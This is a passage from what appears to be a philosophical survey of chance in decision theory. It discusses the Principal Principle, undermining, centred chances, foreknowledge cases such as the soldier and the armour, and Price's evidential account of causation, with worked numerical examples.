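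Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*, offered a repair, and Michael Thau and Lewis published versions of it in the same year. They traced the trouble to T itself. If chances depend on the future, a complete theory of chance contains information about the future, and so it isn't fully admissible. Under their New Principle, the agent takes the chances conditional on the theory:

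Cr₀(O | HT) = ch(O | T)

Here H is the history so far, T is the complete theory of chance, and ch is the chance function that H and T determine. In the example, T is true only if exactly one of the last three tosses lands heads, which has a chance of 3/8. The chance that T is true and all three land heads is 0. The New Principle therefore gives three heads a credence of 0 / (3/8) = 0, which removes the contradiction.

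The New Principle has a strange result for the next toss. The only sequence that begins with heads and keeps T true is heads, tails, tails, which has a chance of 1/8. An agent who is certain of T should therefore have a credence of (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3 in heads, even though the chance of heads is 1/2. This makes sense because she knows that exactly one of the three remaining tosses will land heads. In a world with 1,000 tosses, her credence after a first head would be 499/999, or about 0.4995. So for most practical decisions, a causal decision theorist with a Humean view of chance can keep using the original principle.

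Some philosophers doubt that there is a contradiction, or that Lewis's solution works. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that the original principle might not contradict the Humean view. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, thinks that it does, but that Lewis misdiagnosed the reason and failed to fix the problem. *The Principal Principle and Theories of Chance* (2022) objects that the New Principle seems to require a chance for the theory of chance itself, like the 3/8 for T above. Anyone who thinks that chances don't depend on the future can keep the original principle and avoid this dispute.

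### Chance as an expert

Hall compared deferring to chance with deferring to an expert, and developed the comparison in *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004). One might trust a weather forecaster because she has more information, or because she is better at judging what information shows. In the first case, one should stop deferring on learning something that she doesn't know. In the second, one should ask what her probability of rain would be given that extra information. Lewis's principle treats chance like the better-informed forecaster, which is why it needs an admissibility clause. Hall treated chance like the better judge of evidence:

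Cr₀(O | ch = *p*, E) = *p*(O | E)

Here *p* is a possible chance function, and E can be any evidence to which *p* gives a probability above 0. Suppose the witness to the coin toss reports the result correctly 90% of the time, and that before noon the chance of heads was 50%. There was a 45% chance that the witness would correctly report heads and a 5% chance that the witness would wrongly report heads. The chance of heads conditional on a report of heads is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the agent's credence should be 0.9. She doesn't have to decide whether the report is admissible. If E includes the theory of chance itself, Hall's formula also gives the New Principle.

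No evidence is inadmissible under the formula, because both sides already take the agent's evidence into account. But the formula requires the evidence itself to have a chance, and it is not obvious that every kind of evidence does.

In *Chance as a guide to life*, Bradley (2025) also thinks admissibility is dispensable. In his example, a patient has a 95% chance of surviving an operation, but only a 50% chance conditional on being disposed to react badly to one of the drugs. The patient's credence in surviving given that disposition should clearly be 0.5. But the disposition looks like a historical fact, and if it is admissible, Lewis's principle seems to require a credence of 0.95. Bradley concludes that evidence is admissible only when the outcome's chance is independent of it, and that the notion of admissibility is then uninteresting.

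Lewis could answer that chance is relative to a time. If the patient already has the disposition, her present chance of surviving is 50%, whatever her doctors think. If her chance really is 95%, the disposition must still be unsettled, and learning that she will have it would be information from the future. Bradley's formula is still easier to use, because it gives 0.5 whichever of these descriptions is correct.

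### Starting from choice

None of these principles explains why chance should guide anyone. Lewis explains how chance guides choice by appealing to belief. On his view, an agent's credences are largely dispositions to act, so they naturally guide her choices. If her beliefs about a lottery ticket's chance of winning determine her credence that it will win, those beliefs will guide her choices too. But this explanation assumes that her credence ought to follow the chance.

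Bradley begins with choice instead. He considers two acts, A and A*, that have the same two possible outcomes, a good one, G, and a bad one, B. If the agent is certain that the chances are given by the function ch, his principle, Choice from Chance, is that

A is at least as choiceworthy as A* if and only if ch(G | A) ≥ ch(G | A*).

If the chance of more than 5mm of rain next month is better than even, and an agent can bet for or against that much rain at the same stake and odds, she should bet for it. Bradley thinks every mainstream theory of choice under risk assumes this.

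His theorems rely on some background assumptions:

- **Expectationalism.** The agent ranks acts by expected utility, using the probability of each outcome on the supposition that she does the act. EDT and CDT can interpret "on the supposition" differently.
- **Certainty.** If she is certain of something, she gives no credence to any chance function on which its chance is below 1.
- **Divisibility.** Every possibility can be divided into narrower ones, as ranges of rainfall can.
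- **Credence and utility.** Her credences obey the laws of probability and do not depend on her utilities, which take only finitely many values.

Certainty rules out cases like Arif Ahmed's, in which an infallible oracle tells a soldier that he will either die in armour or survive without it, even though armour still gives him a better chance of survival. Bradley thinks that if such an oracle existed, the present chances would have to reflect what it knows.

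Given these assumptions, Choice from Chance implies a version of the principal principle. The proof compares two bets that pay the same prize, one if E is true and the other if F is true. By Choice from Chance, the agent should prefer the bet on E exactly when E has the higher chance. By Expectationalism, she prefers it exactly when E has the higher credence. So her credences must rank propositions in the same order as the chances do. Given Divisibility, her credences must also equal the chances. A proposition with a chance of 1/2 has the same chance as its negation, so the two must also have the same credence, which can only be 1/2. Ethan Bolker proved that the propositions with probability 1/2 determine all the other probabilities.

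The reverse implication fails. The principal principle makes the agent's credence in G, given the news that she does A, equal to ch(G | A). But a causal decision theorist ranks acts by how likely G would be if she brought A about, and the principal principle doesn't imply that this likelihood equals ch(G | A). Bradley calls the missing requirement Distribution, under which an agent who knows the chances should rank acts in the same order as the lotteries over outcomes that those acts give her.

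He also shows that Choice from Chance implies stochastic dominance, which covers acts with more than two possible outcomes. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of getting something at least that good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Suppose an urn holds 1 red ball, 10 black and 89 white. One ticket pays $1,000 for red and $10 for black, and another pays $1,000 for red and $10 for white. Both give a 1% chance of $1,000, but the chance of at least $10 is 11% with the first ticket and 90% with the second, so the second dominates.

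In another of Bradley's examples, a disease will infect 80% of a population and kill 10% of those infected. A vaccine prevents infection but carries a 15% risk of side effects worse than surviving the disease. Bradley claims that getting the vaccine stochastically dominates going without it, but this isn't quite right.

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
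| Neither infection nor side effects | 85% | 20% |
| Infection, but survival | 85% | 92% |
| Side effects | 100% | 92% |

The comparison is reversed in the second row, so vaccination does not dominate. It may well be the right choice, but that depends on how much worse death is than the side effects. Vaccination would dominate if the risk of side effects were below 8%. This mistake in the example doesn't affect the theorem.

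Bradley allows that the logic doesn't settle whether chance guides belief because it guides choice. He also proves that Choice from Chance follows from Expectationalism and his Principal Suppositional Principle, which says that when an agent knows the conditional chances, her probability for an outcome on the supposition of an act should equal its chance conditional on the act. That principle looks like a rule about belief, so one could equally start with belief. He replies that Expectationalism already includes a claim about desire, namely that a higher chance of something good is better than a lower one.

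Choice from Chance also depends on the claim that conditional chances measure what acts bring about. If the chance of a shark attack given swimming after dark is 0.01%, then deciding to swim after dark must make the chance 0.01%. The claim fails if chances are frequencies, because frequencies can reflect mere correlation, as the customers' 38% success rate did in the button example. Bradley admits that it can also fail on Lewis's later, Humean account of chance. He would rather give up such accounts than Choice from Chance, but a Humean might reasonably prefer the opposite.

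### What EDT and CDT still disagree about

Bradley's assumptions also imply that EDT and CDT assign an act the same value when the agent knows the conditional chances. He illustrates this with a case from Nozick in which you must choose between becoming an academic and becoming an athlete. You may have inherited a fatal disease that also makes people more likely to choose academic life. Suppose a long life is worth 10, a short one 0, and being an academic adds 1. Whether you have the disease is already settled, so your chance of dying early is either 1 or 0, whichever career you choose.

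| | Chance of early death is 1 | Chance of early death is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 1 | 11 |
| Athlete | 0 | 10 |

If you knew which column you were in, both theories would recommend academic life. Otherwise, you have to average the columns, and the theories use different weights. Suppose your credence that you have the disease is 0.5 overall, 0.8 given that you become an academic, and 0.2 given that you become an athlete.

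| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 |
| Athlete | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

In Newcomb's problem, as in the button example, the numbers being averaged are the same and only the weights differ. Since the past is no longer chancy, an agent who knew the chance that the million was in the opaque box would know whether it was there. She should then take both boxes, even under EDT.

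So on Bradley's assumptions, replacing credences with known chances inside each hypothesis can't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. The causal part of CDT is in the weights on the hypotheses, which are credences. An agent with no beliefs about chance must still decide whether to treat her own act as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Bradley cautions that the relation between conditional chance and causation is more complicated in general, because other causes can produce correlations among an act's effects.

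### Accuracy

Richard Pettigrew defends the principal principle without appealing to choice, most fully in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). His argument starts from the idea that credences are better the closer they are to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence in a proposition and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.5 in heads has an inaccuracy of 0.25 however the coin lands. A credence of 0.8 has an inaccuracy of 0.04 if the coin lands heads and 0.64 if it lands tails.

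If the chance of heads is 0.8, the expected inaccuracy of each credence, weighted by the chances, is:

Credence of 0.5: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25

Credence of 0.8: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

If the chance of heads is 0.8, no other credence in heads has a lower expected inaccuracy than 0.8. Pettigrew generalises this to agents who don't know the chances. If an agent's credences violate the Principal Principle, some other set of credences has a lower expected inaccuracy on every chance function that might be the true one. He argues that it is irrational to keep credences when such an alternative exists.

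The main difficulty is that this argument seems to assume what it is meant to prove. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads can calculate expected inaccuracy using her own credence instead of the chance. Staying at 0.5 then has an expected inaccuracy of 0.25, while moving to 0.8 has one of 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, so by her own calculation she should stay at 0.5. Persuading her to move requires convincing her that the chances are the right weights, which is very close to the principal principle itself.

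Pettigrew's premise is weaker than the principle in one respect, since it applies only when all the possible chance functions favour the same alternative. But if someone knows the chance of heads, only one chance is possible, and under the premise she should use it. It also doesn't help much to point out that people whose degrees of belief match the chances usually do better over many tosses, because "usually" here means "with a high chance".

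Humeans have another option, because they hold that the chances depend on what actually happens. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, defends such an account and claims to deduce the principal principle from it. If he is right, someone who asks why she should follow the chances can get an answer that doesn't assume she should. But Humean accounts are also the ones that face the undermining problem, and Bradley would reject any Humean account on which conditional chances don't measure what an act brings about.

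## When the agent has news of the outcome

Lewis's and Sobel's formulas agreed about the button on the machine because the agent's credences matched the chances. If she has inadmissible evidence, such as reliable news from the future, her credences no longer match the chances, and the formulas can rank her options in opposite orders.

### A soldier who knows she will survive

Lewis described the best-known example in a letter to Rabinowicz in March 1982. A soldier can spend everything she has on armour, which would greatly improve her chance of surviving the coming battle but leave her a pauper if she lives. She also has excellent reason to trust news from the future that she will survive. The news doesn't reveal whether she bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether she should buy it, because he saw excellent reasons both ways.

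Rabinowicz replied the next month and put numbers on the case. Survival is worth 100. Ruin costs 10 whether she lives or dies, since she may have a family to support. Her chance of surviving is 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without it. Sobel's formula, if it uses these ordinary chances, gives:

Buy: 2/3 × 100 − 10 = 56.7

Don't buy: 1/3 × 100 = 33.3

The news has no effect on this calculation, because it doesn't change her beliefs about the chances. EDT uses her credence in survival given each act, and that is now 1 for both:

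Buy: 1 × 100 − 10 = 90

Don't buy: 1 × 100 = 100

Lewis's formula would also give 90 and 100 if he were willing to apply it here. Suppose the soldier is certain of the dependency hypothesis K, that armour would raise her chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3. Normally, by the principal principle, her credence in survival given K would be 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. But given the news, it is 1 with or without armour, so the information in K about what armour does has no effect on the result. Lewis's dependency hypotheses keep the formula from favouring an act because it is a sign of things it can't influence, but they don't help when the agent has evidence about the act's own effects.

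Taken literally, Lewis's rule depends on the agent's credences, and chance matters only because credence usually matches it. Sobel's rule, with ordinary chances, uses those chances even when the agent knows how things will turn out.

The disagreement requires very reliable news, but not certainty. Suppose the soldier's source is right 99% of the time, whether she will live or die. Her credence in survival is then 0.995 if she buys the armour and 0.980 if she doesn't. The two acts are worth 89.5 and 98.0 under EDT, so she should still save her money. If the source is right 90% of the time, the credences are 0.947 and 0.818, the values are 84.7 and 81.8, and she should buy. EDT's recommendation switches at a reliability of about 92.5%.

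Lewis had already set such cases aside in 1981, calling them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Rabinowicz thought Lewis could not justify this by dismissing premonitions as irrational, since Lewis wanted his theory to advise imperfectly rational people too. Lewis agreed. He thought precognition and time travel were logically possible, and that suitable evidence could convince a perfectly rational agent that she had news from the future. He worried that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might presuppose something that fails in such a case. Though a committed two-boxer, he did not think the temptation to save the money was just the one-boxer's mistake again.

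This position is coherent, but it doesn't settle whether chance or credence is the proper weight. Lewis endorsed chances as weights only in cases where credences would work equally well.

### Centred chances

Sobel's theory had allowed for another kind of chance, and by February 1982 he thought practical decisions required it. Rabinowicz agreed. He remembers Sobel later giving up the idea, but he kept it himself.

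Even if a fair coin lands heads, its ordinary chance of doing so was 50% before the toss. Centred chances, by contrast, depend on what happens after the choice. If the agent performs an act, the centred chance of an outcome given that act is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If she doesn't perform the act, the centred chance is the chance the outcome would have had, given the act and everything that happens independently of whether she performs it.

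Rabinowicz argues that the value of an act should depend on all the facts, including facts about the future. Someone who accepts a bet and loses has made herself worse off, however generous the odds. On his view, we should first ask what *would* happen if the agent performed the act, and consider what *could* happen only where the first question has no answer.

Sobel's simpler definition of centred chances used the ordinary chance for any act that the agent doesn't perform. Rabinowicz objected that this ignores events her choice doesn't affect. Suppose she declines a bet on heads, and then someone tosses the coin anyway and it lands heads. She would have won if she had accepted, so the centred chance of winning given that she accepts should be 1, although the ordinary chance was 1/2.

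Sometimes the centred chance is neither 0 nor 1 and still differs from the ordinary chance. Suppose an agent can bet that two coins will land the same way up. The first has a 1/2 chance of heads, and someone will toss it whatever she does. The second has a 1/3 chance of heads, and someone will toss it only if she bets. Her ordinary chance of winning if she bets is

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2.

She declines, and the first coin lands heads. To win, she would have needed heads on the second coin too, so the centred chance is 1/3. If the first coin had landed tails, it would have been 2/3. Before the toss, an agent with no news who expects to decline gives heads and tails equal credence, so the centred chances average to 1/2, which is the ordinary chance. Rabinowicz expects the averages of the two kinds of chance to agree in all normal cases, so they should lead to different advice only when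 the agent has news about the outcome.

The soldier has news of the outcome and is certain that she will survive. But she does not know whether she will buy the armour, and the value of each act depends on which one she will choose.

| | If she will buy | If she won't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | 100 − 10 = 90 | 2/3 × 100 − 10 = 56.7 |
| Value of not buying | 1/3 × 100 = 33.3 | 100 |

Let *p* be her credence, after the news, that she will buy. Buying is worth 90*p* + 56.7(1 − *p*), and not buying is worth 33.3*p* + 100(1 − *p*). Buying is better only if *p* is above 13/30, or about 0.43.

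The news raises *p*, because survivors are more likely to have worn armour. If half of 300 soldiers like her buy armour, then on average 100 of the 150 buyers and 50 of the 150 others survive, so two thirds of the survivors are buyers. A soldier whose credence that she would buy was 0.5 before the news should therefore raise it to 2/3. Buying is then worth 78.9 to her, and not buying 55.6. The threshold for her credence before the news is 13/47, or about 0.28.

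So she should buy the armour if she was fairly sure that she would, but not if she was fairly sure that she wouldn't. Rabinowicz admits that it seems very strange for the rationality of an act to depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to do it.

Rabinowicz's figures also assume that a soldier who survives without armour would have had a 1/3 chance of dying if she had worn it. But suppose the arrows would have flown the same way whatever she wore, and armour can only help. By his own rule, we should then hold the flight of the arrows fixed. Anyone who survives without armour would certainly have survived with it, and someone who survives with armour would have had a 1/2 chance of surviving without it. Buying is now worth 90 in both columns of the table, while not buying is worth 50 in the first and 100 in the second. The threshold falls from 0.43 to 0.2. The ordinary chances are still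 2/3 and 1/3, so they don't determine the centred ones. The soldier also needs to know which parts of the battle her armour would influence.

### Chance at the end of time

The definition above relies on what happens "independently" of an act. To make this more precise, Rabinowicz took up John Broome's suggestion that the centred chance is the limit the ordinary chance approaches over time. Take a bet that a fair coin will land heads three times running. The chance of winning is 1/8 at first, 1/4 after one head and 1/2 after two. If the third toss lands tails, the chance drops to 0 and stays there, so the centred chance is 0. In the two-coin case, the chance of winning if she had bet moves from 1/2 to 1/3 when the first coin lands heads, and then stays at 1/3.

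Staffan Angere found a counterexample. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for ever and it never lands heads, which is possible but has probability 0. After any number of tails, infinitely many tosses remain, so the ordinary chance of at least one head is always 1. The limit of these chances is therefore 1, but the centred chance should be 0, because no head ever comes up.

Rabinowicz saw that using the limit only for acts the agent doesn't perform, and the truth for those she does, wouldn't work either. Suppose the agent declines to predict whether the coin will ever land heads. Predicting would have had no effect on the tosses, so given that she predicts, the centred chance of a head should again be 0, but the limit is again 1. He says he doesn't know how to answer this, though he thinks we understand the concept well enough to use it without an exact definition. That seems fair for battles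 and bets, which end after a finite time.

Another problem with centred chances is that they don't fit Lewis's formula. With ordinary chances, one dependency hypothesis can cover both worlds where the soldier buys armour and lives and worlds where she buys it and dies, because the conditional chances are the same in both. If chances are centred, her chance of surviving given that she buys is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so one hypothesis can't cover both. If every act is compatible with every hypothesis, each hypothesis must then fix a definite outcome for each act, which is the assumption Lewis was trying to avoid. Someone who wants centred chances without that assumption has to use imaging.

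Another problem concerns the actual value of an act, as opposed to its expected value. Suppose an agent can pay 1 for a ticket that returns 5 if a fair coin lands heads, and the seller will toss the coin only if the agent buys. If she buys and loses, buying had a value of −1 and was the wrong act. If she declines, buying had a value of 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1.5 and would have been the right act. So whether buying is right can depend on whether she does it, and an agent who tries to decide by asking which act is right can't find out until she has decided. Rabinowicz finds this worrying, but thinks we may be able to live with it. An act's expected value can change with what the agent *thinks* she will do, but not with what she actually does.

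In return, Rabinowicz can explain why Lewis said that a fair coin which is going to land heads *would* land heads if tossed. The centred chance of heads, given a toss, is 1. He also points out that an agent's credence in an outcome given an act always equals the centred chance she expects the outcome to have given that act, even when she has news from the future. This equality is not very informative, because in any world where she performs the act, the centred chance is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, so expecting a high centred chance is the same as expecting the outcome. His version of CDT still uses ordinary chance, but only to evaluate acts in worlds where the agent doesn't perform them.

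### Does foreknowledge raise a new problem for CDT?

Adam Bales argued in *The Pauper's Problem* (2016) that the armour case does not refute CDT. Depending on the imaging function he chose, he could get a version of CDT on which the soldier should buy the armour or one on which the soldier should not. He thought such cases favoured Rabinowicz's version. But if CDT can support either choice, the armour case provides little evidence about which version is right, especially as even Lewis had no firm opinion about what the soldier should do.

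Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, provides some. By foreknowledge he means knowledge about the future that future events themselves cause, as if an oracle could remember what is going to happen. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Someone will toss the coin whether or not the agent buys, and the oracle has told her that it will land tails. With ordinary chances as the weights, buying is worth

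0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = $25,

so she should buy a ticket that she knows will lose.

This is terrible advice, and there are two ways to avoid it. Jack Spencer argues that if the agent knows the coin will land tails, its chance of landing heads isn't really 50%. Gallow thinks the chance is still 50%, but that it is the wrong weight. He requires the imaging function to satisfy two conditions:

- **Strong Centring.** If the agent does perform an act, then what would happen if she performed it is what actually happens.
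- **Causal Independence.** Anything causally independent of her choice would be the same whatever she chose.

Strong Centring alone makes the ticket worth −$50 if she is going to buy it, but leaves it worth $25 if she isn't. This implies that she should buy it whenever her credence that she will buy is below 1/3. Causal Independence corrects this, because the coin would have landed tails whether or not she bought the ticket, so the ticket is worth −$50 either way. Gallow writes that Lewis, Sobel and Rabinowicz had not explicitly discussed this constraint, but Rabinowicz had made the same point against Sobel with the example of the coin that lands heads after the agent declines a bet.

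In another of Gallow's cases, the agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if she flips it, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin has a 2/3 chance of tails, and no money depends on it. The oracle tells her that whichever coin she flips will land tails. If she is going to flip the black coin, flipping it is worth −$90. If she is going to flip the white one, the prophecy concerns only the white coin, and flipping the black one instead would have been worth 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × (−90) = $30. If her credence that she will flip the black coin is *b*, flipping it is worth 30 − 120*b* dollars overall, which is positive only if *b* is below 1/4.

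The three ways of weighing outcomes give the following advice.

| | The $50 ticket | The two coins | The armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chances | Buy | Flip black | Buy |
| Credences given the act, as in EDT and Lewis's formula | Don't buy | Flip white | Don't buy |
| Centred chances | Don't buy | Flip black only if *b* is below 1/4 | Buy only if *p* is above 13/30 |

The ticket example is strong evidence against using ordinary chances when the agent has news about something she can't influence. It isn't evidence against using credences. Using credences also seems sensible for the coins, since you have no reason to bet on heads if the coin you flip is bound to land tails.

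Gallow thinks this reasoning is fatalistic. The agent knows that the coin she flips will land tails, but not that the black coin would land tails if she flipped it. Similarly, the soldier knows that she will survive, but not that she will survive whatever she does. He asks us to imagine a friend facing the same decision. If the friend buys the armour and survives, the armour may well have saved her life, and we shouldn't tell her it was a waste of money. If she goes without and survives, armour would have cost her all her savings for nothing. In his version, the chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without it, and she cares ten times as much about her life as about her savings. Buying is then the better act if her credence that she will buy is above 1/5.

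This is a good reason to think armour can be worth buying even for someone sure to survive. It is less helpful to a soldier who is still deciding, because it supports whichever act she ends up choosing. Gallow himself considers this sensitivity to the agent's predictions a defect in CDT, but he argues that foreknowledge didn't create it.

The standard example is Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there, and Death's predictions are almost always right. The more confident the man is that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. Gallow adds a version in which a fairy godmother has left cake in the city she predicted he would choose, so CDT favours whichever city he expects to visit. The soldier's problem resembles the cake version and the two-coin problem resembles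 the Death version, but neither story about the cities involves news from the future or any chances.

Rabinowicz noticed in 1982 that the armour case resembles the Death case. He conceded that if an agent's credences about her own choice should never affect what it is rational for her to do, then Lewis was right that decision theory doesn't apply to the soldier. But by the same argument, decision theory wouldn't apply to the man in Damascus either, even though he has no abnormal evidence. This makes it harder to defend setting the armour case aside as a special difficulty about chance.

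An agent doesn't always have to take a prophecy for granted while she deliberates. Suppose she can have either $1 or $100, and the oracle says she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should still take the $100. As she does so, she gets evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered the prophecy. The soldier, by contrast, can survive with or without armour, and neither choice gives her much reason to doubt the news.

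Gallow's hardest case for intuition involves no chances. On Christmas Eve there are two presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of them, and the oracle tells you that the present you put it on contains the toy. Putting the sticker on your own present would be excellent news, but it can't change what is inside, so under CDT it doesn't matter where you put it. Under Christopher Hitchcock's decision rule, you should put it on your own. His rule, like one proposed by Reuben Stern, departs from CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge. Gallow replies by imagining that your sister has the sticker and must pay $90 to put it on her own present. If you could see inside the presents, you would think she was wasting her money, whichever of you had the toy.

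That reply assumes that the sticker doesn't influence what Santa packed. Huw Price rejects this assumption. He uses a coin game with news from the future to argue that what counts as a cause depends partly on the agent's evidence and point of view.

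## Treating causal dependence as subjective too

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) argues that Lewis was inconsistent about chance and causation. Lewis let an agent's evidence override the chances when she had news from the future. But he never let it override her beliefs about what causes what, which is why he took both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Price thinks the two cases deserve the same treatment, and he begins with a coin game he calls Chewcomb, short for "chancy Newcomb".

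### The Chewcomb game

God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin. She wins $100 if she correctly bets on heads, $50 if she correctly bets on tails, and loses nothing if she is wrong. Satan, whom she has good reason to trust, then confirms that the coin is fair but adds that it lands tails about 99% of the time when she bets and about half the time when she doesn't.

| | Expected payout using the chances | Expected payout using all her evidence |
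|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

Over 100 games, she can expect about $100 by always betting on heads and about $4,950 by always betting on tails. Someone could still insist on heads because it offers an equal chance of a larger prize. Price calls this imaginary opponent a "Mad-Dog Objectivist" and isn't sure that anyone holds the view. Lewis certainly didn't, since in 1994 he called it an "obvious blunder" to have a credence of 1/2 in heads, given that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses.

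Price then adds the option of not betting, which pays nothing. The agent has no reason to take it, but it affects which weights Lewis's formula can use. Let the dependency hypotheses be that the coin lands heads and that it lands tails. If she has to bet, Satan's information makes her credence in tails 0.99, and Lewis can use that as the weight. If she may decline, 0.99 is only her credence in tails *given that she bets*. The evidential formula can use this conditional credence as a weight, but Lewis's can't. Price concludes that the only weight left is 0.5, and that under CDT she should therefore bet on heads.

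He thinks that this leaves Lewis with three possible answers, all of them bad.

| If she has to bet | If she may decline | Price's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Lewis ignores inadmissible evidence, against his own account of chance. |
| Tails | Heads | Her best bet changes because of an option she has no reason to take. |
| Tails | Tails | Lewis uses the news that her act carries, against his own version of CDT. |

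The answer in the bottom row is easier to defend than Price suggests. If *b* is the agent's credence that she will bet, her unconditional credence in heads is 0.01*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*). Tails is the better bet when this is below 1/3, which happens when *b* is above about 0.34. Both bets have a positive expected payout, so an agent who knows that she is rational can be almost certain that she will bet. Her unconditional credence in heads is then close to 0.01, and she should bet on tails under CDT too. Price could reply that an agent has no credences about her own act while she is deliberating, a view he defends later in the paper. But then it is unclear why her credence in heads should be 0.5.

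### A coin in place of the predictor

Another of Price's games is harder for Lewis. Tomorrow an opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. The agent can take that box alone or with a transparent box containing $1,000. Satan tells her that the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. The payoffs and credences are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so EDT again favours taking one box.

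Under Lewis's formula, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more if the dependency hypotheses are again that the coin lands heads and that it lands tails. But his official hypotheses are about chances, and the only one to consider here is that the coin has a 50% chance of tails whatever she does. She is certain of it, so only the value of each act given that hypothesis matters. If she calculates those values from her credences, as the formula literally requires, she gets $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she should take one. Price notices the same ambiguity in the betting game.

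Lewis's defenders can reply that he set such cases aside, along with the armour case. Price objects that the original Newcomb problem is also extraordinary, so anyone who sets the coin version aside has less reason to trust CDT's answer to the original.

The exclusion keeps Lewis consistent, but only a version of CDT that puts chances into its hypotheses needs it. Gallow's version holds fixed how the coin lands, as it did with the $50 ticket. On this version, the agent should bet on tails in the first game, provided she expects to bet, and take both boxes in the second. Price anticipated that causalists might distinguish the two games, because someone who wins by betting on tails would have won nothing by betting on heads, whereas someone who takes one box would, according to causalists, have been $1,000 richer taking both. He replied that they would still need a formula that gives both answers,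 and Gallow's does. The coin games are therefore a good argument against weighting outcomes by chance when the agent has news from the future, but not yet an argument against taking both boxes.

### Causation as an expert

Price's case for one-boxing depends on his account of causation. Hall had compared chance to an expert on what the evidence supports. Price compares causal dependence to an expert on something narrower, the credences in outcomes given acts that an agent needs when choosing. On this view, which he calls EviCausalism, B depends causally on A if and only if an expert who cared about B, and was deciding whether to bring about A, would have a different credence in B given A than in B overall.

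Price arrives at this through the coin game with boxes. Hall thought that chances take all the evidence into account. If so, then given Satan's information, the chance of tails is 99% if the agent takes one box and 1% if she takes both. She decides which chance applies, so if causing something means raising its chance in this way, her choice influences the coin. The original Newcomb problem has the same pattern of evidence, so Price concludes that the agent's choice there influences what the predictor did earlier.

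On this account, CDT and EDT no longer compete. Price treats a decision theory that uses chances as one that uses credences, plus the principal principle. He likewise treats CDT as EDT plus the principle that an agent's credences in outcomes given acts should follow her causal beliefs. Causal beliefs are still useful because most people are bad at reasoning about probabilities, and knowing what causes what lets them avoid doing so.

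Price allows people to keep the ordinary notion of causation, on which nobody can influence yesterday's prediction, provided they treat Newcomb's problem as an exception to CDT. Lewis similarly treated inadmissible evidence as an exception to the principal principle. Whether causation is subjective or ordinary, Price thinks the agent should take one box. Price rejects only the view of most two-boxers, who accept both the ordinary notion of causation and CDT without exceptions.

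EviCausalism also gives one-boxers a new answer to the complaint that they left $1,000 behind. Defenders of EDT have usually conceded that one-boxers would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. An EviCausalist says that she would have got only $1,000, because the prediction would have been different.

### Which correlations count

To avoid the absurd conclusion that people could rid themselves of a gene by not smoking, Price asks whether a correlation would survive if a random device chose the act. Suppose the gene gives half the population cancer, and a coin toss decides who smokes. Half of each group will get cancer. With the utilities used earlier, −10 for cancer and 1 for the pleasure of smoking, smoking has an expected utility of −4 and abstaining −5. So an agent whose credences match the random trial should smoke, even under EDT. Price says that an agent who takes abstaining as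 evidence that she lacks the gene has made a mistake about probability.

But real smokers don't choose at random, so Price has to explain why they should reason as if they did. He relies on the bilking argument. If some earlier fact were a reliable sign of what an agent was about to do, and she could find it out beforehand, she could then do the opposite. Price concludes that while she is deliberating, she can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle know before deciding.

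This argument may prove more than Price wants, since a closed box can be opened. If the agent could in principle find out what is in the opaque box, it implies that she should ignore the correlation between the contents and her choice, and take both boxes. Price discusses a version with two transparent boxes, and doubts whether someone who could see the money and still trusted the predictor would really have a choice. For the standard version, he needs the contents to be inaccessible to her in a stronger sense than being in a closed box.

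The random test also limits Price's support for one-boxing. He recommends taking one box when the predictor is something like a seer, who would be right even if the agent chose by tossing a coin. A predictor that relied on brain scans or personality tests couldn't predict the toss, so Price thinks the agent should take both boxes in that case.

### Paying to say "Click!"

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, develop this view into a dilemma for causalists. Their example comes from a 1954 paper by Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. He keeps doing it for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to carry on, even though someone had posted the letter the day before. Price and Liu give the case the same structure as Newcomb's problem by adding a charge of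 tuppence for each "Click!". Whatever is in the envelope, the man would save tuppence by keeping quiet, yet he avoids far more in bills by paying.

In 1954 Dummett called the connection "quasi-causal", because he thought a cause begins a process leading to its later effects. By 1964 he was willing to call such connections backwards causation. Price and Liu ask how a causalist could decide which description is right.

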